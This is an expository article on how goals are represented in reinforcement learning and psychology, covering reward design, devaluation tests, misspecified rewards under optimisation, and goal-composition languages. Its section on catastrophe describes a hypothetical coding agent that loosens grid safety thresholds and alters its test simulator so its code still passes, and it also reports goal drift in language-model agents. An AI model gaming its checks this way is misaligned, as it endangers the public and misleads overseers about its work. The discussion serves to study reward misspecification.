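# Goals as given constraints on behaviour and goals as representations that can be designed

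## What it means to take a goal as given or to design it

A goal is what an agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, is trying to bring about. Psychologists study goals to explain behaviour, and computer scientists write them down to produce it. The most exact vocabulary for goals, which psychologists also use, comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Most of this work takes the goal as given. An experimenter tells the participants what to do, or a programmer sets the score, and researchers study what happens next. A smaller body of work is about the goal itself and the different ways to write it down.

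An exercise in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a robot whose designer wants it to escape from a maze. The designer gives the robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, but after practising for a while the robot is no better at escaping. Taking this goal as given means asking which behaviour meets it. Any behaviour that eventually gets the robot out does, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. Treating the goal as something to design means asking whether +1 for escaping was a good way to write it. It probably wasn't if the designer wanted the robot to escape quickly. The same chapter mentions a common alternative, −1 for every step before the escape, which encourages the robot to be quick.

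Abel and Ho (2026) write in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that goals are typically "taken as fixed and imposing constraints on desirable behaviors". On this fixed-goal view, one takes the goal as given and works out which behaviour satisfies it. On the goal-design view, the goal is a representation that one can assess, compare with alternatives and rewrite. One can then look for constraints on the goals themselves, for example by asking whether a goal language (a set of basic goal expressions with rules for combining them) is rich enough to capture the behaviour of interest, or whether two ways of writing a goal capture the same behaviour.

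Abel and Ho present the design question as an addition and do not suggest that taking goals as given is a mistake. Judging how a goal is written still requires taking it as given to work out what behaviour it favours. For example, the designer of the maze robot cannot fault +1 for escaping until someone notices that it makes slow escapes as good as fast ones.

Both views can apply to the same goal at the same time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who tries to maximise whatever reward Alice sets up. Bob takes the reward as given. Alice has to decide what the task is and then find a signal that conveys it to Bob, and Abel and colleagues treat reward as an answer only to the second problem. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and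 Gureckis (2024) also ask what a goal is and how best to represent one. They find "maximise future reward" too limited an answer, both for people who specify goals to machines and for agents that set their own tasks.

### Three senses of "fixed"

A "fixed" goal can be one that comes from outside the agent, one that never changes, or one that nothing may override. People easily confuse these meanings. The contrast between taking a goal as given and designing it concerns only where the goal comes from.

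In reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. They always place the computation of reward there because it defines the agent's task. Rewards can therefore be external even when they are computed inside the body, as they presumably are in an animal's brain. They are also external when the agent knows exactly how they arise but cannot change the rule that produces them.

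A goal from outside can still change over time. The *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift in language-model agents compared the goal agents received at the start of a simulation with the goals they stated at the end. The longer the agents had spent on an intermediate, instrumental phase of the work, the further their stated goals had moved. When the only pressure was a switch of goals, agents that drifted mostly stated a hybrid of the original goal and the competing one. A goal that someone chooses for themselves can also stay the same, as when a person resolves at twenty to run a marathon every year and does so.

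A rule can be inviolable, in that nothing may outweigh it for the agent who follows it, and still be open to revision by the people who wrote it. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a person may not kill one innocent even to stop somebody else from killing three, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* works through. His prohibition limits what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than setting a goal of having fewer killings. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, includes "hard constraints" of much the same kind in the constitution it wrote for Claude. Claude must never assist a bioweapons attack, whatever the instructions or arguments, but the constraint does not tell it to prevent such attacks. Yet Anthropic calls its list of constraints the "current" one, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that the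 whole document replaced a constitution from 2023.

### One goal in numbers

Suppose the maze robot starts at a junction. The left corridor reaches the exit in three steps and the right corridor in five, and there is a wall straight ahead. The environment consists of the places the robot can be (the states), the moves it can make (the actions) and the rules for how a move takes it from one place to the next. Sutton and Barto also include the reward in the environment. Abel and colleagues remove the reward and keep the rest, so the goal can vary while the maze stays the same. From here on, "environment" has this narrower meaning.

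A policy is a rule that specifies what the robot does in each state. The example needs only three policies: taking the left corridor, taking the right corridor, and pushing against the wall forever.

A reward function gives a number to each step. It is a Markov reward function if the number depends only on the latest step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). A function that gives a robot a bonus for reaching an exit only if it has already visited a far corner is not Markov, unless the state records that visit.

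Rewards arrive one at a time, so a designer needs some way to add them up. The usual method is discounting. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how late it comes, and the value of a policy π from the starting state s₀ is the expected discounted sum:

V^π(s₀) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …]

Here R₁ is the reward for the first step, R₂ for the next, and so on, and E is the average over any randomness in the maze or the policy. This maze has none. With γ = 0.9 and +1 for escaping, the only reward in the left corridor comes on the third step, so its value is 0.9² = 0.81. In the right corridor the same reward comes on the fifth step, so its value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With −1 per step, the left corridor is worth −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71, and pushing at the wall forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

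| Policy | +1 for escaping, no discounting | +1 for escaping, γ = 0.9 | −1 per step, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left corridor (3 steps) | 1 | 0.81 | −2.71 |
| Right corridor (5 steps) | 1 | 0.66 | −4.10 |
| Push at the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Each column yields a preference ordering, a ranking of policies from better to worse with ties allowed. Without discounting, the two corridors tie, so the robot has no reason to prefer the quick way out, which is the problem in Sutton and Barto's exercise. With discounting, left ranks above right, and right ranks above the wall. Penalizing the robot for every step produces the same ranking, although the numbers are very different.

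### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho explain what such numbers mean using a distinction from linguistics and logic. Syntax concerns the form of expressions and the rules for building them from smaller pieces, while semantics concerns what they refer to. In their example, about a dog called Rex, "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" is a well-formed English sentence, but "chased Rex the neighbor's cat" is not, though it uses the same words. "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" has a different syntax from the first sentence because it is passive, but both describe the same state of affairs. A reader works out that state of affairs from the parts of the sentence and how the grammar combines them.

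Abel and Ho apply this to reinforcement learning. Rewards are the basic expressions. Value combines them across time, by adding later rewards to earlier ones, and across possibilities, by weighting rewards by how likely they are. The meaning of the whole is an ordering of policies. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and neither does a value of 4.3, because stretching or shifting the whole scale of values doesn't change which policy comes out ahead. In the maze example, every value in the last column of the table is nine times the value to its left, minus ten (before rounding), so a robot choosing between the policies would make the same choice with either column. Rewarding a discounted escape and penalizing each step therefore express the same ordering, much as an active sentence and its passive version express the same meaning.

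The ranking of policies depends as much on the rule for combining rewards as on the rewards themselves. The first two columns have the same reward, +1 for escaping, but rank the policies differently only because one of them discounts. The ranking also depends on the environment. If the left corridor were bricked up, the same reward and discount would rank the right corridor first. A reward function is therefore more like the phrase "the neighbor's cat", which refers to different animals on different streets, than like a proper name such as "Rex".

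Treating an ordering of policies as the meaning of a goal is a choice. An ordering carries more information than a best policy because it also ranks the failures. For example, a robot that takes the long corridor has done better than one stuck at the wall. But Abel and Ho expect that there are many reasonable accounts of what goals mean, and they start from reinforcement learning to have something definite to work with. Markov reward is one of eleven goal languages they list. They speculate that every account of goals that concerns experience will ultimately reduce to some preference relation.

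### What sets a goal apart from a habit

Not everything that steers behaviour is a goal. Abel and Ho pick out two properties that they think motivate most formal accounts of goals, without claiming that the two define a goal.

Goals control rational behaviour. Someone whose goal is to run the Boston marathon will draw up a training plan, eat properly, turn up for practice and be at the starting line on the day. The goal directs behaviour towards whatever makes success more likely, and it can override other impulses. In this it differs from a desire, which may have no effect on what a person does, and from a habit, which affects behaviour but not necessarily in a sensible way.

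The other property is compositionality, which means that goals combine with other representations and the combination changes behaviour systematically. A runner who adds the goal "avoid injury" to "run the marathon" still goes out to practise but builds up the distance slowly. Goals also combine with knowledge. If the runner then learns that regular stretching helps to avoid injury, they will start to stretch, though their goals haven't changed. Abel and Ho call this flexible use of new knowledge perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

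Psychologists use reward devaluation, also called outcome devaluation, to test whether an action is goal-directed. The review *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals first learned a simple action, such as pressing a lever, to earn a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the animals developed an aversion to the reward. Finally, he returned them to the task and measured how much they still performed the action when no reward arrived.

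The lever must deliver nothing during the test, because if it still delivered the spoiled food, an animal could learn afresh that pressing now leads to something nasty. When nothing comes out, an animal that presses less must have combined two things it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is no longer worth having. An animal acting from habit keeps pressing, because the lever triggers the pressing whatever the food is now worth. Abel and Ho illustrate the test with a rat whose water has moved to a new place in a maze. Strictly speaking, this changes where the outcome is rather than what it is worth, but the reasoning is similar.

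According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), when a food loses its value, animals tend to press the lever for it less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. Researchers no longer need to make the animals ill to test this. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes to fill up on the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing the lever. On another day they filled up on a different flavour, to rule out fullness alone as the explanation. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavour they had worked for.

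*Predictive representations* also covers a formal version of the distinction. A model-based controller records which actions lead to which outcomes, and chooses actions using that record and the current value of the outcomes. A model-free controller uses only a stored estimate of how good each action has proved in the past. Two maze robots, one of each kind, could behave identically for months. If the exit then lost its value, the model-based robot could stop heading for it at once, while the model-free robot would keep making the same turns until new experience changed its estimates. The model-free robot's designer expressed a goal as a reward, but the robot itself holds no separate goal that anyone could replace.

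The devaluation test gives less clear-cut results in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit and colleagues report five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that tried and failed to turn goal-directed actions into habits through repetition alone. The logic of the test still holds, but long practice is not by itself good evidence that a person's goal no longer guides the action.

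Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version of the outcome-devaluation test for language-model agents, as part of a plan for studying compulsive behaviour. Two identical copies of an agent would train on rewarded responses, one briefly and the other at length. The experimenter would then either set the reward to zero without telling them or tell them that the outcome is now worthless, and would test them without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber do not trust behaviour alone to show whether an agent is acting from habit, because a machine can solve such a simple task in many ways. They would also silence the pathway inside the network that leads from cue to response and see whether the agent became sensitive to the outcome again. This is possible only if an experimenter can tell the agent's goal-directed and habitual parts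 apart.

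## A goal taken as given: how it sorts behaviour and where this fails

Once someone has settled on a goal, they still have to sort the possible behaviours. The political scientist Edward Banfield described a simple version of this in *Ends and Means in Planning* (1959). The decision-maker lists every action open to them, works out what would follow from each, and picks the one whose consequences they prefer. Banfield added that nobody can do this perfectly, because the list is usually far too long.

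Newell and Simon (1976), two founders of artificial intelligence, described how a machine with limited processing power can solve a problem without first listing every possible solution. It generates possible solutions one after another until one passes the test that defines the problem. A more intelligent machine applies the same test but tries promising candidates earlier.

### Conditions, maxima and limits

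The simplest test is a condition that a behaviour either meets or doesn't. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, describes a goal as a set of constraints on one or more consecutive states. The constraints can be strict, such as reaching a pair of coordinates in a maze, or loose, such as finding either a red object or a wooden one. Its formal definition of a goal has two parts, a compact code for the target and a function that measures progress towards it. A Stanford University chapter on logic programming gives the example of building a stack of three blocks. Any three blocks will do, and the other blocks can lie anywhere, so many states meet the condition and none counts as better than another.

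For the maze robot, a condition might be to get out within four steps. The left corridor (three steps) meets this condition, but the right corridor (five steps) and pushing at the wall do not.

A quantity to maximise ranks behaviours instead of dividing them into two groups. The planner returns the policy with the highest value:

π̂ = argmax_π V^π(s₀)

The difference matters when the options are poor. If the left corridor is blocked, no behaviour meets the four-step condition, and a planner can only report that the task is impossible. A robot whose goal is to take as few steps as possible will use the right corridor. A maximiser choosing among finitely many policies always has an answer, however bad the best policy is.

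A designer can also use both forms at once, and maximise one quantity subject to a limit on another:

maximise V^π(s₀) subject to C(π) ≤ c

Here C(π) is whatever the designer wants to limit, such as battery use, and c is the most they will allow. Suppose the left corridor is steep and uses six units of battery, while the right one uses four. A robot told to get out as fast as possible goes left, but with a limit of five units it goes right.

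The designer could get the same choice by giving the robot penalty points, for example 1 for each step and 1.5 for each unit of battery. The left corridor then adds up to 12 points and the right one to 11. But a penalty allows trade-offs that a limit rules out. If the right corridor were ten steps long and still used the same amount of battery, it would add up to 16 points, and the robot would go left and use six units, whereas the limit would still send it right.

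### Goals to reach and conditions to maintain

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls a goal transient if the agent can achieve it and set it aside, and invariant if the agent must respect it continuously. A self-driving car has transient goals such as reaching its destination, completing a parking manoeuvre or charging its battery to 80%. Avoiding collisions is an invariant goal, and so is keeping a bank balance above zero.

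A car needs both to reach its destination and to avoid collisions. A car that never leaves the garage avoids every collision but doesn't arrive, and one that arrives may have hit somebody on the way. The two goals also need different checks. A passenger can confirm that the car has arrived by looking out of the window. A single crash shows that the car has failed to avoid collisions, but no number of safe miles completes that goal.

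Sifakis distinguishes these goals from the car's mission, which is to carry people from one place to another. The mission is the same on a highway and in a city centre, but the car's goals differ. Someone can therefore take the mission as given and still revise the goals that serve it.

### Simon on what organisations want

In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), Herbert Simon doubted that the distinction between a goal and the constraints on it was very meaningful. He considered the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The nutritional requirements determine the diet as much as cost does, even though it seems natural to call low cost the goal and the requirements constraints. Simon argued that an acceptable course of action has to satisfy a whole set of requirements, and that calling one of them "the goal" is largely arbitrary. He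 thought it usually made more sense to call the whole set the goal.

Simon allowed that one requirement may be singled out as the goal because it motivates the person deciding, or because it guides their search for options while the rest are used to test the options found. Two departments of a firm can therefore seem to have different goals while working within much the same constraints. For example, a sales department might start from what customers want and then check whether the factory can make it, while the production department starts from what the factory makes cheaply and checks whether anyone will buy it.

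Simon's argument fits decision-makers who stop at "good enough" better than it fits maximisers. In the diet problem, a solver cuts cost as far as the constraints allow, but exceeding the vitamin C minimum does not improve its solution. Because a maximiser pushes the objective this far, a mistake in the objective can do more damage than a slightly wrong limit.

Research on firms partly supports Simon's account. *Structuring the situation* (Greve, 2023) reviews the Carnegie School, the tradition of organisation theory that grew out of work by Simon and others. In its model, a firm has a threshold for each of several goals, such as profit, safety and market share, and looks for something to change when performance falls below one of them. Well over 200 studies support the model, though most of them concern profit. There is also some evidence that firms respond to goals separately, such as the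 finding that accidents lead to improvements in safety. But the goals are not always separate. Researchers found that airlines with low profits and poor safety records brought forward purchases of safer aircraft, although low profits might be expected to delay them. Greve also notes that there is little evidence yet on whether individual employees settle for "good enough" on the goals their employers assign them.

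### The case for taking the goal as given

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon counted the way actions lead to payoffs among the "givens" that a rational chooser works within and does not calculate. He later explained in *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* (1976) that this saves a lot of work, because economists who assume that firms maximise profit, and do so rationally, need no psychology to predict what a firm will do. Simon meant this as a criticism, but engineers benefit from the same saving.

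Separating goals from means mainly helps engineers by letting them ask for something without knowing how to get it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of rewarding an agent for curing cancer. This separation also keeps apart two questions that people settle in different ways. According to TheorizeIt's summary of Simon's theory of management, *Administrative behavior, theory of*, evidence can show whether a means works, but only authority or agreement can settle which ends to pursue.

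A fixed goal also provides a test that stays the same while people try different methods. Without one, a team could call any result a success by changing its goal.

Taking a goal as given also helps assign responsibility. Firms assign each goal to a unit, a manager or a particular employee, as Greve describes, so someone can be asked to explain when results fall short. For AI systems, Sifakis treats accountability as a question for institutions, separate from how the agent behaves. Institutions can use a written goal to help decide who is responsible. If the maze robot takes ten thousand steps to escape and its designer rewarded only escaping, the designer is at fault. If the designer penalised every step and the robot still takes that long, the fault is more likely to be in the learning method. Fault is harder to assign when a trained system's learned goal may differ from the one its developers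 wrote.

### A small error under stronger optimisation

None of this helps if the designer has written down the wrong goal. Let r* be the reward that captures what the designer wants, and r̂ the reward that the agent actually maximises. Suppose the designer of the maze robot wants it to get out quickly without breaking walls. Under r*, the robot loses 1 point for each step and another 100 for breaking a wall. It never occurs to the designer that the robot could break a wall, so r̂ includes only the penalty for each step.

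The wall straight ahead has one weak panel. A precise shove on the first step knocks it down, and the robot is out on the second. Suppose the robot has 100,000 movement plans to choose from, and only one of them does this. With γ = 0.9 as before, the values are:

| What the plan does | Number of plans | Value under r̂ | Value under r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes at the wall forever | 50,000 | −10 | −10 |
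| Takes the right corridor | 25,000 | −4.10 | −4.10 |
| Takes the left corridor | 24,999 | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| Breaks the panel | 1 | −1.90 | −101.90 |

The two rewards agree on every plan but one. A designer who tested a few hundred plans at random would almost certainly conclude that r̂ was fine.

Whether the error matters depends on how hard the robot optimises. In a common model, the robot chooses each plan with probability proportional to e^(λV̂), where V̂ is the plan's value under r̂ and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the robot chooses at random, and as λ grows, it becomes almost certain to choose the plan with the highest V̂.

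| λ | Chance of breaking the panel | Average value under r̂ | Average value under r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | −6.70 | −6.70 |
| 1 | 0.007% | −2.99 | −3.00 |
| 3 | 0.04% | −2.73 | −2.78 |
| 10 | 12% | −2.62 | −14.26 |
| 20 | 99.8% | −1.90 | −101.67 |

Up to λ = 3, more optimisation improves the average under both r̂ and r*. Beyond that, the average under r̂ keeps improving while the average under r* collapses, so someone watching only r̂ would see steady progress throughout the table.

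### When there are too many errors to patch

A designer who found the broken panel could fix the problem by adding a penalty for breaking walls. Marklund and colleagues consider environments with too many such surprises to patch in advance. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. It gets a reward for reducing outages and for passing regular simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes improve the agent's score on both measures but create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

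In their model, the designer's true reward r* gives each outcome a score between −1 and 1. At the start, the designer conveys some information about r*, for instance by writing code or choosing between pairs of outcomes, and this information determines the reward r̂. The agent knows the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected r̂. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about, and Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist. They contrast these with deontological objectives, which assess the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate what people do.

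Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two ways of being uninformed. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. V₀ is the best expected result of a policy that contains no information about the environment or r*. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random score for camera images is far more dangerous, because it might rearrange the whole world to produce a picture that scores well. V̄ is the best expected result of maximising a reward unrelated to r*, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that result. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is well above them. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. A catastrophe in this sense is always worse than doing nothing useful, but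 it need not destroy the world.

Their main theorem gives the least information that r̂ must contain about r* if a fully capable agent is to stay at or above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d_KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the two rewards, in bits. The designer's message must be at least about that long. On the right, p is the probability that a capable agent brings about a given outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might be in, for the outcome where this average is highest. The other factor, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different a coin that lands heads with probability V† is from one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. It grows as good outcomes become rarer.

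The paper explains the 1/p with a toy case in which all outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups and only one group is attainable. The agent knows which group it is, but the designer didn't when writing r̂. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest r̂. To be reliably safe, r̂ must therefore rank a safe outcome highest in nearly every group, and the designer has to supply the information for each one. Describing a single safe outcome would hardly help, because the agent could attain it only one time in 1,000.

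The theorem assumes that what is desirable can't be inferred from what is attainable, and that the score of one outcome can't be inferred from the score of any other. The second assumption is untrue of people, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters, with identical scores within a cluster and independent scores between clusters. The formula is the same, except that p now refers to reaching any outcome in a cluster. They argue that this need not make p larger. In a deterministic environment where the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable, p doesn't change. That condition is plausible for a cluster of near-identical outcomes, but much less so for a broad one such as "every future without a blackout", where generalising would save a designer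 the most work.

The amount of information required by the formula depends on quantities that nobody has measured. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or less than 300 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues' estimates are much larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem shows how the required information grows as good outcomes become rarer and particular outcomes harder to attain, but the conclusion that no designer could supply it depends on these estimates.

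Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can convey, some r̂ and some optimisation pressure λ together do better than V₀, provided only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Their λ works the same way as the one in the maze example, where r* was also highest at a moderate setting. But the theorem establishes only that a good setting exists, and the maze designer could not have found it by watching r̂.

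Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model close to the one they started from or by stopping training early. Either way, they give up some of what a more capable system could do. Marklund and colleagues' other remedy is to keep updating r̂ while the agent works. The designer can comment on what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. The designer then no longer treats the goal as fixed. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to determine when this would prevent a catastrophe.

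Marklund and colleagues also say their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. But developers often train a system and then freeze it, and a frozen system doesn't explicitly maximise any reward once it is in use. They acknowledge this and call for research on when frozen systems are safe. Until that research is done, their theorems apply more directly to an ideal maximiser than to the models people use.

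### Wrong content or the wrong language

The maze designer's mistake was in the goal's content. A penalty for breaking walls is another number attached to a step, so the designer could have written it in the same language. In *Ends and Means in Planning*, Banfield gives the example of a man who burned down his house to get rid of the rats. The man could easily have said that he wanted to keep the house, but he did not consider it. The failures that Marklund and colleagues analyse are also errors of content. In their model, r* and r̂ are both reward functions over outcomes, so the designer can always express what they want in that language, and their only problem is conveying enough information.

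In other cases a designer knows exactly what they want but can't write it down. For example, a Markov reward can't express the bonus for visiting the far corner before the exit. Abel and Ho discuss a more general result, that in any finite environment there is some way of dividing policies into good and bad that no Markov reward function can express. The designer needs a richer language or states that record more, and asking them more questions won't solve the problem.

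The language can also lead a designer to write the wrong content. A reward that depends only on outcomes can't require an agent to get its results honestly, unless the description of the outcome includes how the agent got them. Something similar happens in firms, which put their goals into numbers because accounting systems can track them. Greve reports that decision-makers' attention then typically narrows from the broad goal to the measured one. For example, a firm that wants a healthy workplace might concentrate on its rate of sick leave. Greve points out that managers may still have the broader goal in mind, and may look beyond the number when a bad figure prompts them to investigate. A system that receives only the number can't look beyond it.

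## How simple goals combine into complex ones

Abel and Ho use a rat and three pieces of cheese to show that combining goals is different from combining behaviours. Goal A is to reach a large cheese and a small blue one. Goal B is to reach the same large cheese and a small pink one. Suppose the large cheese is ten metres straight ahead, the blue one is two metres to the left of the halfway point, and the pink one is two metres to the right. The best path for each goal bends towards its small cheese, so averaging the two paths sends the rat straight down the middle, where it misses both small cheeses. If the rat wants all three, its best path goes to the blue cheese, across to the pink one and on to the large one, a distance of 14.8 metres.

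Following one path and then the other isn't right either. A rat that finishes path A and only then turns back for the pink cheese walks 16.2 metres and ends up in the wrong place. In Abel and Ho's notation, where π* is the best behaviour for a goal and ⊕ is a way of combining two things:

π*_A ⊕ π*_B ≠ π*_(A⊕B)

The rat calculated its path for goal A without considering the pink cheese, so the path contains no information about where the pink cheese is or how far out of the way it would be. To find the best path for both goals, the rat has to combine the goals first and then calculate a new path. This is why composition applies to goals rather than behaviours. Two behaviours can be combined directly without harm only when pursuing one goal doesn't change the best way of pursuing the other.

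Researchers have developed several languages for combining goals. One chore is enough to compare them: a household robot has to load a dirty cup into the dishwasher without stepping on a wet patch of floor.

### And, or and not

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) combines tasks the way logic combines statements. "A or B" gives each outcome the higher of its two rewards, and "A and B" gives it the lower. "Not A" flips the rewards by subtracting A's reward from the sum of the highest and lowest rewards available.

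Suppose four objects are lying around and the robot's task ends when it picks one up. In one of Nangue Tasse and colleagues' experiments, reaching a goal earned 2 and every other step cost 0.1. With 2 for a wanted object and −0.1 for an unwanted one, the rules give:

| Object | Cup | Dirty | Cup and dirty | Cup or dirty | Not cup | Average of cup and dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty cup | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.1 | 2 |
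| Clean cup | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.95 |
| Dirty sock | −0.1 | 2 | −0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Clean sock | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2 | −0.1 |

The last column shows an approximation to "and" that earlier researchers used. It rewards objects that meet only one of the conditions. If a clean cup is one step away and the dirty cup is twelve steps away, a robot that loses 0.1 per step gets 0.85 for the clean cup and 0.8 for the dirty one, so it picks up the wrong cup.

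The algebra requires all tasks to share the same environment and every action to have a predictable outcome. The tasks may differ only in the rewards for their final states, and each of those rewards must take one of two values. The robot can combine "cup" with "dirty", but it can't add "keep off the wet floor", because the rewards along the way are the same for every task. It can't add "then take it to the dishwasher" either, because the task ends once the robot has the cup.

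Abel and Ho call the assumptions minor and suggest applying the algebra to the goals "run the marathon" and "do not get injured". The algebra works here only if the state at the finish line records whether the runner got injured on the way.

Within these limits, an agent that has learned some basic tasks can carry out any combination of them with no further learning, which the rat could not do. An ordinary value function doesn't store enough information for this, because it reflects only the nearest goal. A robot that has learned to fetch the nearest cup, and separately the nearest dirty object, may have learned nothing about a dirty cup further away. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a separate value for every possible goal, with a large penalty for reaching a different one. The agent can then combine these values by the same rules used to combine the rewards, and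 the result is exactly right for the combined task.

Two basic tasks can be combined into 16 tasks, and K basic tasks into 2^(2^K). In a simple video game, an agent learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares. It could then collect blue squares, objects that were blue or square, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) found a simpler description in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*. Under the same assumptions, a task amounts to a list of the end states that count as success. "And" keeps the end states that appear on both lists, "or" merges the lists, and "not" selects every end state missing from a list. The agent needs to learn only two tasks, one in which every end state counts as success and one in which none does. It can then assemble the values for any other task from the values of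 these two.

The shortcut fails when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose a robot is reaching into a crowded sink. Reaching left gets it a cup 80% of the time and a sponge otherwise. Reaching right gets it a plate 80% of the time and a sponge otherwise. Reaching into the middle gets it a cup or a plate with equal chances and never a sponge. Left is best for "cup" and right is best for "plate", but the middle is best for "cup or plate", and comparing the first two behaviours would not reveal that. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in the worst case every possible list of wanted end states requires a different action. With 16 end states, there are 65,535 such lists.

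The combined goal is as clear as before, and a robot that planned for it from scratch would reach into the middle. In practice, slight uncertainty does little harm. When Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made an agent's moves go wrong at random, its combined behaviour stayed close to the best possible when errors were rare, but fell further short as they became common.

### Putting goals in order

The robot's chore has an order (first the cup, then the dishwasher) and a condition that applies throughout. Linear temporal logic can express both. It adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not", and a formula in it is either true or false of a whole course of events. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give the main operators:

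- Next (○): the condition holds at the next step.
- Eventually (◇): the condition holds at some point.
- Always (□): the condition holds at every step from now on.
- Until (U): one condition holds until another becomes true.

The chore is then:

◇(pick up dirty cup ∧ ◇ load it) ∧ □ ¬ on wet floor

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The robot must pick up a dirty cup at some point, load it later, and never be on the wet floor. The two halves of the formula correspond to Sifakis's transient and invariant goals. To keep the machine off until it has something in it, a designer could add (¬ start machine) U load it.

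Small differences in form can change what a formula permits. Richens and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot that has to go to the kitchen and turn on the dishwasher in the next step:

◇(in kitchen ∧ ○ turn on dishwasher)

A robot can wander into the kitchen fifty times, do nothing, and still satisfy this formula on its fifty-first visit. To require the robot to get it right on the first visit, the designer needs "until":

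(¬ in kitchen) U (in kitchen ∧ ○ turn on dishwasher)

A formula, like any condition, does not rank the ways of satisfying it. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual aim is to maximize the probability of satisfying it, though agents may have difficulty learning from such a goal.

### A memory that switches the reward

A reward machine keeps the order of the steps and still gives the agent a number at every step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of memory states, with one to start in and some that end the task. A rule moves the machine from one memory state to another when certain events happen, such as picking up a cup. Each memory state has its own reward function, so the same action can earn different rewards at different stages. In a simpler version, which is enough for the chore, the machine just outputs a number after each event:

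| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cup yet | Robot reaches the dishwasher | No cup yet | 0 |
| No cup yet | Robot picks up a dirty cup | Carrying a cup | 0 |
| Carrying a cup | Robot reaches the dishwasher | Finished | 1 |
| Either | Robot steps on the wet floor | Failed | 0 |

The reward for reaching the dishwasher is 1 or 0 depending on what happened earlier, so it is Markov only if the state includes both the robot's position and the memory state. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), each memory state represents the agent's progress towards the goal, and a separate state represents unrecoverable failure.

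Toro Icarte and colleagues write goals this way mainly so that the agent can read them. Programmers usually hide the reward function from the agent, which has to discover by trial and error what earns a reward. Suppose the robot reaches the dishwasher before it has found a cup. An ordinary agent learns only that going to the dishwasher doesn't get it a cup. An agent that can read the machine also calculates what the same trip would have earned if it had been carrying a cup, so it has already learned something about the route to the dishwasher by the time it finds one. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the basic version of the method, in which the agent keeps a table of values, still arrives at the best policy if the agent tries every action in every state often enough.

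They also tried breaking the task into stages and learning the quickest way through each, which can lead to the same problem the rat had. Suppose one dirty cup is two steps away but twelve steps from the dishwasher, while another is four steps away and three from the dishwasher. The quickest way to complete the first stage is to take the nearer cup, but the whole chore then takes 14 steps instead of seven. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the same mistake with coffee machines in an office. The method often learned good behaviour quickly, but it could settle permanently on a poor route.

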